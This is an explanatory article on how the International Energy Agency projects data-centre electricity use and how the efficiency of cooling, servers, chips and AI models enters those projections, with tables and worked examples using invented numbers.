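# The International Energy Agency on the Efficiency of AI Chips, Models and Data Centres

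## How the IEA projects data-centre electricity use, and where efficiency enters

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Paris that publishes data, projections and policy advice on every part of the energy system. It has 32 member countries, including the United States and Japan, and 13 association countries, including China and India.

The IEA has written two long reports on artificial intelligence (AI) and electricity, *Energy and AI* in April 2025 and *Key Questions on Energy and AI* in April 2026, which updated the projections. Much of both concerns data centres, the buildings full of computers in which companies train and run AI models. Their future electricity use is hard to predict, in large part because of efficiency. Total consumption keeps rising even though a given piece of computing needs less and less electricity. How much an efficiency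 gain changes the IEA's totals depends on how the agency calculates them, and some kinds of gain barely change them.

### What uses the electricity

A data centre houses IT equipment, which consists of servers (the computers that process data), storage systems and networking devices. It also has cooling, lighting, and batteries and generators for power cuts. In a modern data centre, servers use about 60% of the electricity on average, storage about 5% and networking up to 5%. The IEA estimates that cooling uses about 7% in an efficient hyperscale centre, the giant kind that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft operate, and more than 30% in a less efficient enterprise centre, which a business or institution runs for its own use. The remaining data centres are colocation and service-provider centres, which rent space or computing power to many customers.

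Conventional servers use only central processing units, the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Accelerated servers also have accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or tensor processing units (TPUs), which do many calculations in parallel and so suit AI. There are no comprehensive data on how much of the world's computing is AI, so the IEA uses the electricity consumption of accelerated servers as a proxy. By that measure, AI used 15% of data-centre electricity in 2024. The agency calls the proxy imperfect because some AI work runs on conventional servers and some accelerated servers do other work, such as scientific computing.

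The same machines can use very different amounts of electricity depending on how their owners run them. The utilisation rate, the share of available computing capacity in active use over a period, averages below 20% in small enterprise centres and reaches 50% in hyperscale ones. Idle power, the power a server draws when doing no work, has fallen from around 60% of maximum rated power in 2010 to around 35% in modern servers. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a facility's total electricity use divided by that of its IT equipment. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling and other overhead use no electricity, and 2.0 that they use as much as the IT equipment.

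### The calculation

The IEA works from the bottom up, starting with a count of servers, using a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in the United States has developed over two decades. Market-research firms track how many servers manufacturers ship each year and forecast shipments a few years ahead. For the 2025 report, the agency took its main shipment series, covering 2019 to 2028, from the firm IDC and compared it with data from other firms and published research. It then estimated the number of servers in operation from shipments and an assumed server lifetime. After 2028, the agency continues the trend.

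The next step turns machines into power. The methodological annex to *Energy and AI* gives this formula for a server:

$$E = (P_{\max} - P_{\text{idle}}) \times u + P_{\text{idle}}$$

Here $P_{\max}$ is the most power a server draws in operation, not the rated power on its label, a distinction that matters most for accelerated servers. $P_{\text{idle}}$ is the power it draws when doing no useful work, and $u$ is the utilisation rate. The right-hand side is an average power, so it must be multiplied by 8,760 hours to give a year's electricity use. The agency then adds the electricity used by storage and networking, and multiplies the sum by PUE, separately for each region and type of data centre.

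Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company runs 1,000 servers at a utilisation rate of 50%. Each server draws at most 10 kilowatts (kW) in operation and 3 kW when idle. The average server then draws (10 − 3) × 0.5 + 3 = 6.5 kW, so all 1,000 draw 6.5 megawatts (MW). Storage and networking add 0.5 MW. With a PUE of 1.3, the whole centre draws 7.0 × 1.3 = 9.1 MW, or about 80 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in a year.

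The IEA bases server lifetimes, power draw and utilisation rates on estimates for the United States, which it applies to the rest of the world. It takes idle power from a benchmark database for conventional servers and from the research literature for accelerated ones. It assumes that networking equipment is always fully in use and that storage utilisation never changes. PUE depends on the type of centre and the regional climate.

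For most of these inputs, the annex names a source but does not give the values. It does give the results: installed capacity, PUE, electricity use and load factor (average power as a share of installed capacity). The agency also offers these series as a datafile titled *Energy and AI* (2025). In the table, a gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours.

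| Data centres in 2024 | IT capacity (GW) | Load factor | PUE | IT electricity (TWh) | Total electricity (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 31 | 53% | 1.14 | 146 | 166 |
| Colocation and service provider | 23 | 48% | 1.53 | 94 | 144 |
| Enterprise | 14 | 45% | 1.92 | 55 | 106 |
| World | 68 | 49% | 1.41 | 295 | 416 |

The load factors are only partly what the definitions would lead one to expect. Idle power of 35% and a utilisation rate of 20% imply an average draw of 48% of the maximum, close to the 45% for enterprise centres. But at 50% utilisation the same sum gives about 68%, and the table has 53% for hyperscale centres. Two things probably explain the gap: 50% is the top of the range, and the IEA counts capacity at rated power, which servers seldom reach. (These sums are not the IEA's own.)

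### Where efficiency enters

Neither the number of queries that people send to AI models nor the electricity per query appears anywhere in this calculation.

Some kinds of efficiency enter the calculation directly. In the invented data centre, cutting the idle draw from 3 kW to 2 kW lowers the year's consumption from 80 GWh to 74 GWh, and cutting PUE from 1.3 to 1.2 has almost exactly the same effect.

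Suppose developers halve the computation an AI model needs to answer each query. If the company then answers twice as many queries, or uses the spare capacity for other work, the 1,000 servers run as before and the total stays at 80 GWh. If the servers instead stand idle more often and utilisation drops to 25%, consumption falls by a quarter rather than half, because idle servers still draw power. The formula could reflect that fall through a lower utilisation rate, but the IEA takes its utilisation rates from estimates of how US servers run, and its method does not link those rates to the efficiency of models.

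A chip that does twice as many calculations per watt reduces total electricity use only if buyers order fewer chips or each chip draws less power, and the IEA's 2025 report describes a trend towards bigger servers. A server with two accelerators has a rated power below 2 kW, while one with eight can exceed 10 kW. The IEA expects these larger servers to be a significant share of the stock of accelerated servers by 2030.

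A more efficient AI model lowers the IEA's near-term projection only if manufacturers ship fewer servers or servers that use less power. The shipment forecasts take account of demand, and the forecasters presumably have some view of how efficient models will become, but the IEA's published numbers don't show how much they allow for this. The agency can also adjust for software gains directly, as it does in its High Efficiency Case, where less IT equipment meets the same demand for computing.

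Servers are a firmer basis for a projection than AI queries or construction plans, because they are physical products that companies make and sell. A projection built from queries would need data on how often people use AI, for what, and on which models, and the IEA notes that no comprehensive statistics on the frequency and depth of AI use exist. Construction plans are also a poor guide. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users waiting for a grid connection grew from 63 GW to more than 230 GW in just over a year, while the state's record peak demand is 85 GW. About three-quarters of the users in the queue were data centres at the end of 2024. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* notes that only a limited and uncertain share of such projects may ever be built. However, counting servers cannot show how much electricity a given improvement in AI models saves.

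### The Base Case and its alternatives

The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, follows industry forecasts of server shipments under current regulation. It starts from an estimate in the web chapter *Energy demand from AI* that data centres used 415 TWh in 2024, about 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption. For 2025 the IEA gives 485 TWh, a rise of 17%. The 2025 figure is 1.7% of the 28,600 TWh of world consumption given in *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, an IEA release on its 2026 mid-year update. For 2030 the IEA projected around 945 TWh in its 2025 report and 950 TWh in its 2026 report, or about 3% of world demand.

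In the annex tables, installed IT capacity rises from 68 GW in 2024 to 174 GW in 2030. This added capacity alone would raise consumption to about 1,060 TWh if the load factor and PUE stayed the same. The IEA assumes small improvements in both, which lower the total to 946 TWh, a reduction of roughly 11%. The 1,060 TWh and 11% figures are rough calculations from the IEA's data, not the agency's own estimates. The 11% also excludes any efficiency gains that have already reduced the number or power of the servers in the forecast.

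AI accounts for much of the increase. The 2026 report projects that electricity consumption by AI-focused data centres, those with large numbers of accelerated servers, will more than triple between 2025 and 2030 to around 465 TWh, while yearly shipments of accelerators will grow by a factor of 2.2. Consumption grows faster than shipments because it depends on all the servers in use, and new servers arrive faster than old ones retire. By 2030, operators are projected to add around 20 GW of accelerated servers a year, not counting cooling or conventional servers.

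Two other cases vary the amount of computing. In the Lift-Off Case, people adopt AI faster and the supply chain keeps up, which raises consumption to about 1,260 TWh in 2030 and 1,720 TWh in 2035. In the Headwinds Case, AI companies struggle to make money, investors pull back and local constraints delay construction, so consumption reaches about 670 TWh in 2030 and then levels off near 700 TWh.

### Why the central figure hardly moved in 2026

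Between the two reports, the IEA raised its projection of data-centre electricity use in 2030 by only about 5 TWh, even though investment was growing quickly. The largest technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the agency expected that to rise by 75% in 2026.

The IEA attributes this to a shortage of memory chips, not of money. AI chips need large amounts of high-bandwidth memory, and a gigabyte of it takes three times as much factory capacity to make as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while manufacturers' inventories shrank from almost four months' supply to around three weeks'. A new factory takes about two years to start up, so the shortage could last at least until late 2027. Analysts cited in the IEA's 2026 report estimate that current memory production can support at most about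 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. The Base Case already adds capacity at roughly that rate, which leaves little room for faster growth.

Electricity supply is slow to expand too. Transformers take two to three years to arrive and gas turbines about five. A grid connection can take five to ten years in many places. Local opposition also blocked or delayed 20 projects in the United States in the second quarter of 2025, with an estimated investment of $98 billion.

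The Lift-Off Case is now closer to the Base Case in the near term, because shortages rule out the fastest growth. The Headwinds Case diverges from the Base Case later than before, because so much investment is already under way. The shortages should ease after 2030, and the IEA thinks consumption could exceed its earlier range. It maintained this view in a June 2026 slide deck with the same title as the report, *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026).

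Shortages also weaken the one way better models could lower the projection. While buyers want more accelerators than manufacturers can make, if one developer needs fewer, other customers will mostly buy the rest. The IEA does not say this explicitly, but it follows from a forecast limited by supply.

The agency later published *World Energy Outlook 2026*, its main annual report, on 19 November; *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026) is one of its chapters. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 summarised the data-centre findings in *IEA拉响能源“需求警报”* (2026). According to the article, investors will put about $4 trillion into data centres by 2030, and fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 GW, roughly the peak demand of the United Kingdom. The article gives no new total in terawatt-hours, so it is unclear from this source whether the Outlook changed the 950 TWh figure.

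### Past consumption is an estimate too

The 415 TWh figure for 2024 is an estimate from the same kind of model as the projections. Very few governments require data centres to report their electricity use, and most operators do not publish it separately. Analysts therefore have to estimate past use from server sales, and they disagree about almost every step. Some count a building's full design capacity, although many buildings are partly empty. Others use outdated PUE values. Load factors differ between workloads and machines, and good data on the number of accelerated servers are scarce and often expensive.

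The resulting range is wide. The IEA's *Data centre modelling approach presentation* (2025), a set of slides from February 2025, put data centres' share of world electricity demand in 2022 at between 0.9% and 1.3%, with the top of the range more than 40% above the bottom. Drawing on *Data Centre Energy Use* (Kamiya and Coroamă, 2025), a critical review of existing models, the IEA concludes that careful estimates combining several kinds of evidence broadly converge on values near its own. The review comes from a technology programme that carries the IEA's name, so it is not a fully independent check.

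The IEA describes the 17% growth in data-centre electricity use in 2025 as in line with its projections. But the 2025 total of 485 TWh most likely comes from the agency's model, which uses server shipments for both past and future years, and not from meter readings. If so, the agreement shows that manufacturers shipped about as many servers as the IEA expected. It is much weaker evidence that the model's assumptions about utilisation, idle power and PUE are right.

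## Efficiency of cooling, servers and chips

The clearest efficiency gain in the Base Case comes from cooling and other overhead. The average PUE falls from 1.41 in 2024 to 1.29 in 2030, which the IEA estimates will save around 90 TWh. Gains in servers and chips are harder to judge. Each generation of accelerators does more calculations per watt, but they also draw more power. The servers that waste the most electricity account for little of the growth in consumption.

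### Cooling and other overhead

The 90 TWh saving is consistent with the fall in PUE from 1.41 in 2024 to 1.29 in 2030. Dividing the Base Case total of 945 TWh by 1.29 gives about 733 TWh for IT equipment in 2030. At the 2024 PUE, the same equipment would bring the total to 733 × 1.41, or about 1,033 TWh, which is 88 TWh more. Overhead still grows, from about 121 TWh in 2024 to 212 TWh in 2030, because IT equipment will use two and a half times as much electricity. The IEA's latest total for 2030 is slightly higher, at about 1,000 TWh in the Outlook's Stated Policies Scenario, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). With that total, the same change in PUE would save about 93 TWh.

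A data centre's PUE is largely determined by its location and original design. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling system uses additional electricity to remove it. Sites in cool climates can rely on outside air for much of the year, while those in hot climates have to run chillers more often. Replacing the cooling system of a working data centre, or adding liquid cooling to a building without the pipes for it, is difficult and expensive. In its 2026 report, the IEA therefore expects the less efficient sites to take years to disappear.

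Average PUE can still fall quickly, because most of the equipment running in 2030 will be new. IT equipment will use about 438 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. If every existing site stays at its present PUE, the sites that house this extra equipment would need a PUE of about 1.21 for the average to reach 1.29. The IEA does not publish this calculation. A PUE of 1.21 is plausible because the best hyperscale centres already achieve 1.1 to 1.2, but it is demanding because some of the growth will be in colocation centres, which now average 1.53, and enterprise centres, which average 1.92.

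The IEA attributes the improvement mainly to better cooling technology and management. It expects companies to move out of enterprise centres only slowly, with the centres' share of server capacity falling to just below 20% by 2030. An individual company can still cut its overhead by two-thirds and its total electricity use by a quarter by moving from a centre with a PUE of 1.6 to one with a PUE of 1.2.

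Wu and Brocklehurst (2025), in *Total Energy Model 4.0*, are less optimistic about PUE. They built a separate model of data-centre energy use for 4E, a technology programme set up under the IEA's auspices but legally independent of it. They found PUE in the United States and Europe had been fairly stable for several years, and they do not expect it to improve. New minimum standards would not change this, they expect, because most data centres there already meet them. They see continued progress in Asia, particularly in China, where recent data centres match the best elsewhere. The United States and Europe use about 60% of the world's data-centre electricity. If PUE stays flat in both, the fall in the IEA's average has to come largely from Asia.

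### The limits of PUE as a measure

An average PUE depends heavily on how analysts weight the sites. The IEA's 1.41 weights sites by their IT electricity use, so a hyperscale centre counts for far more than a company's server room. A plain average of the IEA's figures for hyperscale, colocation and enterprise centres is 1.53. A survey that counts every site once could give an even higher figure, because small sites are numerous and tend to be inefficient.

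Reporting bias works in the opposite direction. Most of the PUE data that Wu and Brocklehurst used came from hyperscale companies' sustainability reports and from large centres in a voluntary European scheme. They consider the data accurate but think these sites are probably more efficient than those in the wider market, since operators of inefficient sites have less reason to publish.

A deeper problem is that PUE does not measure useful work. Some overhead also stays the same when the servers use less electricity. In the hypothetical data centre from the previous section, the IT equipment draws 7 MW at a PUE of 1.3. Suppose half of the overhead is fixed and half varies with the IT load.

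| Invented data centre | IT equipment (MW) | Overhead (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 7.0 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 1.30 |
| With more efficient servers | 5.0 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 1.36 |
| With extra servers left idle | 9.0 | 2.4 | 11.4 | 1.27 |

More efficient servers cut the site's electricity use by a quarter but worsen its PUE, while idle servers raise electricity use by a quarter and improve the PUE.

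The IEA multiplies IT electricity by PUE in its projections, so any electricity that servers save also reduces cooling electricity proportionally in its model. In the example, this method would predict that the more efficient servers save 2.6 MW, but they actually save 2.3 MW.

### Idle power and utilisation

Servers' idle power has fallen since 2010, and computing has moved to hyperscale centres, which keep their servers busier. Both changes have reduced the electricity that servers waste while doing little.

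The table uses the IEA's formula for server power to estimate how much electricity servers still waste. It compares the electricity a server uses per unit of work with what it would use if it were always fully busy. The last column shows the most an operator could save by eliminating idle power or keeping the server fully in use. The first three rows use the IEA's figures for idle power and utilisation. The last row uses Wu and Brocklehurst's assumptions that AI servers run at 80% utilisation for two-thirds of the year and 40% for the rest, and that idle power is a fifth of the maximum. Neither the IEA nor Wu and Brocklehurst made these calculations.

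| Server | Idle power | Utilisation rate | Electricity per unit of work (fully busy = 1) | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, 2010 | 60% | 20% | 3.40 | 71% |
| Enterprise, modern | 35% | 20% | 2.40 | 58% |
| Hyperscale, conventional | 35% | 50% | 1.35 | 26% |
| AI server | 20% | 67% | 1.10 | 9% |

The IEA thinks the operational gains of accelerated servers "may be reaching their limit" because these servers are already busy most of the time and their idle power is low. Conventional servers have much more room to improve, and the agency expects significant gains from them over the next decade, particularly through lower idle power.

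The room for improvement is mostly in conventional servers, where growth is slow. In the Base Case, they account for only around 20% of the increase in data-centre electricity use to 2030, while accelerated servers account for almost half.

It is also unclear whether idle power is still falling. Wu and Brocklehurst analysed results from a standard server-efficiency test and found no change over time in the ratio between maximum and idle power. Their performance data from that test start with processors launched in 2015, so both findings could be right if most of the fall since 2010 came in the first few years. In that case, the large further reductions the IEA expects would require the decline to resume.

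An accelerator with a high utilisation rate can still be inefficient, because a chip can be in use and yet spend much of its time waiting for data. The IEA's 2026 report lists better scheduling of GPUs among the ways to cut electricity per workload, although it warns that reported savings depend heavily on the starting point.

### Performance per watt and power per server

The performance per watt of leading accelerators has improved by roughly 30–40% a year over the past decade, according to the IEA, which used data from the research group Epoch AI. At that rate, it doubles every 25 to 32 months. The sample consists of Nvidia's flagship data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs, so it describes the best new chips rather than the average chip in use. The gains have been uneven and are gradually slowing as it becomes harder to make transistors smaller.

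Performance per watt counts only calculations. Moving data between processors, memory and other servers takes a growing share of the electricity that AI systems use, so the efficiency of a whole system can improve more slowly than that of its chips.

Tests on actual AI tasks should be a better guide, but their results depend greatly on how analysts process them. Wu and Brocklehurst used MLPerf, a public set of AI benchmarks, and found that accelerators had become about ten times as efficient in a few years. An earlier analysis of the same dataset, by Tschand and colleagues, found an improvement closer to a thousandfold. Wu and Brocklehurst compared chips with a common reference, Nvidia's H100, and excluded tests that had no H100 result, while Tschand and colleagues measured improvement from the earliest result. Relatively few of the tests included power measurements.

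A chip can do more per watt and still draw more power if its speed rises faster than its efficiency. Nvidia's Ampere chips, from 2020, are rated at around 400 W, and its Blackwell chips at 1,000 W. If performance per watt rose by 30–40% a year over the four years between them, a Blackwell chip would do seven to ten times as many calculations per second for two and a half times the power.

Manufacturers are also packing more chips into each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. Closely connected chips can work as a single computer, with shorter delays and smaller electrical losses between them. An Ampere rack has 32 chips and draws around 13 kW, while a Blackwell rack has 72 and draws 130 kW. The IEA's 2026 report gives 600 kW, about the peak demand of 65 households, for a rack of Nvidia's next architecture, Rubin.

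In the Base Case, the electricity use of accelerated servers grows by 30% a year from 2024 to 2030, or almost fivefold in total. If the average chip in use also became 30–40% more efficient each year, those servers would do 23 to 36 times as many calculations in 2030 as in 2024, and almost all of the efficiency gains would go into extra computing. This is a rough illustration, not an IEA estimate.

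Better chips spread more slowly when operators keep old ones longer. The IEA projects that the number of servers in use will grow by more than 60% by 2030, and around a third of that increase comes from servers staying in service longer, which holds back average efficiency. Wu and Brocklehurst expect AI servers to be an exception, with a lifetime of four years compared with 5.7 for conventional ones. An operator that cannot get more power from the grid can do more computing by replacing its old chips, and can then undercut competitors that keep theirs.

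### Cooling and powering dense racks

Dense racks produce too much heat for air to remove easily, so they increasingly need liquid cooling. Liquids carry much more heat than air and may also make the waste heat easier to reuse.

Very dense racks are also hard to supply with power. At today's standard 400 volts, they would need thick copper cables and lose substantial amounts of electricity as heat, so some designs move to 800 volts. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, and because the loss in a cable is proportional to the square of the current, the same cable would lose a quarter as much. The IEA instead emphasises that the cable can be a quarter of the size. Builders cannot get both benefits in full, because a cable with a quarter of the copper has four times the resistance and loses as much electricity as before.

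The new designs also replace alternating current with direct current, which reduces the number of conversions between the grid and the chip, each of which loses some electricity. Solid-state transformers could do much of this conversion. They use 70% less material than traditional transformers, but today's models are less efficient at their peak than the best liquid-filled ones and are only beginning to reach the market. Many data centres will continue to use 400-volt alternating current.

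In large AI systems, chips that work together on one model tend to calculate and pause at the same moments, so a data centre's power draw can swing by tens of megawatts in less than a second. Capacitors and batteries can absorb these swings. Software can also smooth them, but this may waste electricity. If the servers use that extra electricity, it counts as IT consumption and makes the site's PUE look better.

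### Slow growth until 2015, fast growth since

Efficiency has held back data-centre electricity use before. Consumption in the United States almost doubled between 2000 and 2005, and many people feared it would keep growing at that pace, but growth slowed sharply around 2007–2008. From 2005 to 2015, world consumption rose by only 3% a year, or about a third in total, while internet traffic, mobile broadband subscriptions and active social media accounts each grew by more than 25% a year, or more than ninefold in total.

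The IEA attributes data centres' efficiency gains to more efficient hardware, lower idle power and the move from enterprise centres to larger ones. Enterprise centres' share of data-centre capacity fell from 85% in 2005 to around 28% today.

Data centres' electricity consumption grew by 10% a year from 2015 to 2024, accelerating sharply from around 2017. Several efficiency gains slowed, including those from the move out of enterprise centres. But growth in internet traffic and similar measures of demand also slowed, so ordinary internet use does not explain the acceleration. The IEA points to cloud computing, online media, wider use of social media and AI. The capacity of accelerated servers grew four times as fast as total server capacity. Accelerated servers use much less electricity per task, but they also made possible many tasks that conventional servers could not do.

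Server numbers give a rough idea of how much each cause mattered. They grew by 4% a year from 2005 to 2015 and by 8% a year from 2015 to 2023. That four-point increase accounts for a little over half of the seven-point rise in the growth rate of electricity use. The rest must come from more electricity per server, including its share of overhead, which reflects both more powerful machines and slower efficiency gains. This division is not the IEA's, and it cannot fully separate demand from efficiency, because companies would have bought fewer servers if each had done more work.

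The decade of slow growth is therefore weak evidence that efficiency will limit electricity use again. The largest efficiency gains in that decade came from replacing underused servers in inefficient buildings, and the IEA considers the move out of enterprise centres mostly complete. AI servers are already heavily used and start out in efficient buildings, so they leave less room for the same gains.

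### Technologies that could bring further savings

The IEA's 2025 report rates 16 technologies and approaches by their adoption and potential energy savings, to show where new savings might come from. The ratings range from one to four dots, with no numerical values attached, and don't account for any increase in use that the savings might cause. The table gives the number of dots for half of the entries.

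| Technology or approach | Adoption in 2025 | Expected adoption in 2030 | Potential savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| New cooling methods, such as liquid cooling | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Memory placed closer to the processor | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Low-power processors | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Photonic circuits, which process information with light | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the brain's structure | 1 | 2 | 4 |
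| Energy-efficient algorithms | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Small models for specific tasks | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The IEA rates the potential savings at only two dots for all the hardware it expects to be most widespread by 2030. Photonic and neuromorphic chips could save more but will probably still be uncommon. Low-power processors are the main exception, with large potential savings and fairly wide expected adoption.

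According to the 2026 report, custom chips designed for particular AI workloads can deliver more performance per watt than GPUs of the same generation. Stacking memory and processors vertically reduces the electricity needed to move data, but it concentrates heat and makes chips harder to manufacture. Optical links, which use light instead of electrical signals to connect chips or racks, are closer to wide use than photonic processors. Manufacturers have begun producing them for the switches that connect racks, and links between chips should follow from around 2027–2028. The IEA considers their effect on total consumption uncertain.

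Only two of the 16 entries in the 2025 table have four dots for both expected adoption and potential savings. They are energy-efficient algorithms and small task-specific models, which are both software.

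## Efficiency of AI models and the energy used per task

Software can cut the energy per task, the electricity used to complete one request, without new hardware. Google reported a 33-fold fall in one year for a typical text request. The IEA puts the general rate of decline at tenfold or more every year, but the evidence for that is thin. Text requests use too little electricity in total to account for the data centres companies are now planning.

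### How software saves electricity

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes the whole request at once, then writes the answer one token at a time. Writing the answer usually takes most of the energy. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's parameters (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory.

In a study by Microsoft researchers, Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, estimate the energy of a request from the server's power draw $P$, the number of tokens in the answer $L$, and the number of tokens per second $T$ that the server writes for all its users together. In simplified form:

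$$E = \text{PUE} \times \frac{P \times L}{T}$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a server in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 handles one request at a time. It draws 4 kW and generates 100 tokens a second, so a 300-token answer uses 4 watt-hours (Wh). If the server handles many requests together, it might draw 7 kW but generate a total of 2,000 tokens a second. The same answer then uses 0.35 Wh.

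Batching, or handling requests together, saves energy because the chip reads the parameters once and uses them for every request in the batch. The additional savings shrink as batches grow, and large batches need more memory and can make users wait longer.

Other techniques reduce the work for each token:

- **Smaller models** have fewer parameters to read. Developers often make them by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. Oviedo and colleagues cite energy reductions of five to ten times.
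- **Mixture-of-experts models** activate only the parts of themselves most relevant to the request. In a test by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a mixture-of-experts model with 120 billion parameters, used 1.84 Wh for a 25-token answer. Llama 3.1, which has 70 billion parameters and activates all of them, used 4.91 Wh.
- **Caching** stores intermediate results for earlier tokens, so the model does not have to repeat those calculations for each new one.
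- **Lower-precision arithmetic**, or quantisation, stores numbers with fewer digits. Going from 16 bits to 8 lets Nvidia's H100 chip write 1.4 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second.
- **Speculative decoding** uses a small model to draft several tokens, which the large model then checks together. It can double or triple the speed.

Companies can also send easy requests to small models and keep large ones for hard requests. But according to the IEA, competition and users' expectations lead them to deploy more capable models than many tasks need.

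### The IEA's figures for different tasks

For its 2025 report, the IEA and Sasha Luccioni, then a researcher at Hugging Face, tested freely available models on H100 chips, counting only the electricity used by the GPUs. For its 2026 report, the agency took its text and reasoning figures from AI Energy Score, a public benchmark that also uses H100s and counts only GPU electricity.

| Task | Model in 2025 | Wh in 2025 | Model in 2026 | Wh in 2026 |
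|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, 1.7 billion parameters | SmolLM2 | 0.1 | – | – |
| Text, 9 billion | Yi-1.5 | 0.3 | – | – |
| Text, 70 billion | Llama 3.3 | 4–5 | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, reasoning off | 0.05 |
| Text, large mixture of experts | Mixtral 8x22B | about 6 | Qwen3-235B | 0.31 |
| Text with reasoning | – | – | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, reasoning on | 7.6 |
| Image | Stable Diffusion XL | 1.7 | – | – |
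| Six-second video | CogVideoX-5b | 115 | – | – |
| Agent task | – | – | Estimate, reasoning off | 1.14 |
| Agent task with reasoning | – | – | Estimate, reasoning on | 50 |

In the 2025 tests, the 70-billion-parameter model had about 40 times as many parameters as the smallest model and used more than 40 times as much electricity. Mixtral was much larger still but used only about 45% more electricity than the 70-billion-parameter model, because it activates only some of its parameters. Generating a short video of fairly low quality took about as much electricity as charging a laptop twice. The IEA also estimated from published research that batching would roughly halve the energy per task. Its estimates covered batches of up to eight.

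A reasoning model writes out long intermediate working before it answers. In the 2026 figures, turning reasoning on raises the same model's electricity use about 150-fold, which is an extreme case. Fortune (2025) reported that reasoning took 30 times more electricity on average across 40 open models tested by AI Energy Score. The length of the answer can affect electricity use more than the size of the model. On the AI Energy Score leaderboard, a model with 3 billion parameters uses 12.8 Wh per request with reasoning on, more than the 70-billion-parameter model in the table.

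An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, calling the model and other software. The IEA estimated the electricity agents use, rather than measuring it, by assuming four to six calls to the model per task and scaling up the electricity by the number of tokens. It says the results indicate only the order of magnitude.

### Why the two sets of figures do not show a trend

The apparent 80- to 100-fold fall in one year in the 70-billion-parameter row may partly reflect differences in how the tests were set up. AI Energy Score tested two of the IEA's 2025 models in February 2025, two months before the IEA published its results, and measured 0.008 Wh for SmolLM2 and 0.023 Wh for Yi-1.5, about a thirteenth of the IEA's figures. The models and the type of chip were the same, so this gap must come from the test setup. Longer answers in the IEA's tests are a likely cause.

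Even within the benchmark, similar models can use very different amounts of energy. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters uses 1.7 Wh per request, 34 times as much as the DeepSeek model in the table, which is built on a Llama model of the same size.

The benchmark could not capture all of the industry's progress. To compare models fairly, its AI Energy Score methodology tests them on the same chip with a batch size of one request, so its results do not reflect gains from new chips or better batching.

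Neither set of figures reflects the energy use of a commercial service well. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that tests such as the IEA's from 2025, which were run without the usual optimisations, overstate energy per request by 4 to 20 times. Counting only GPUs understates it, because this leaves out other server components, idle machines and cooling.

Long answers use a lot of electricity even in more realistic tests. ML.ENERGY's *Release* (2026) announced a new version of a benchmark that imitates commercial conditions, including batching. Oviedo and colleagues report that the benchmark gives a median of 7.45 Wh for DeepSeek-R1 on Nvidia's newer B200 chips, with answers averaging more than 11,000 tokens.

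### What Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have published

Google has published the most detailed figure from a commercial service. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured power across the machines that serve the Gemini assistant and found that the median text request used 0.24 Wh in May 2025, less than a television uses in nine seconds. Accelerators used 0.14 Wh of this, processors and memory 0.06 Wh, and idle machines and building overhead about 0.02 Wh each. The figure excludes training, data storage, users' own devices and the external network.

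Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that an average ChatGPT query uses 0.34 Wh, but he did not explain what the figure covered. The Microsoft researchers simulated open models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100s rather than measuring their company's own services. They found a median of 0.31 Wh, with half of all requests between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. The IEA's 2026 report cites 0.34 Wh from an earlier version of the Microsoft study.

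These three figures agree that an ordinary text answer takes about 0.3 Wh, although one is a measured median, one an unexplained average and one a simulation. They say little about total consumption, which depends on the average over all requests, long ones included. In the Microsoft simulation, the average ordinary request takes about 0.56 Wh, nearly twice the median. (That average is calculated here from the study's total for a billion requests.)

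### The claim of a tenfold fall every year

The IEA states that better software and hardware have cut energy per AI task by "at least an order of magnitude annually in recent years". The long-run trends in its own 2026 report imply a much slower rate. The report cites 2024 research by Ho and colleagues, which found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Combined with the roughly 1.35-fold yearly gain in chips' performance per watt, this would cut energy per task 3.8-fold a year. A tenfold fall would need a further 2.6-fold reduction.

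The shortfall is probably larger, because Ho and colleagues studied the computation needed to train models, not to run them. Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training text, while the computation for each token of an answer depends mainly on the number of parameters. If developers use better methods to reduce parameters and text equally, a 2.8-fold reduction in training computation makes the model only 1.7 times smaller. With better chips, energy per task then falls about 2.3-fold a year. Developers can reduce it further by training small models on more text, as many now do. None of these combined rates comes from the IEA.

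Better ways of running models could supply the rest. Oviedo and colleagues expect gains of 1.5 to 5 times from the software that serves requests, 1.5 to 10 times from models, and 1.5 to 2.5 times from hardware and data centres. They think a realistic combination would cut energy per request by a factor of 8 to 20. They expect this over the next generation of hardware or models, not every year, and some of the gains can happen only once. A company that already batches its requests cannot gain that saving again, and numbers already stored in 4 bits cannot be shortened much further.

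The strongest evidence for the IEA's claim is the 33-fold fall in Google's energy use per task between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues at Google attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to better use of machines. Together these make a factor of about 32, which leaves almost nothing for other causes. The IEA credits the fall to model architecture and hardware, but the Google researchers credit it to software.

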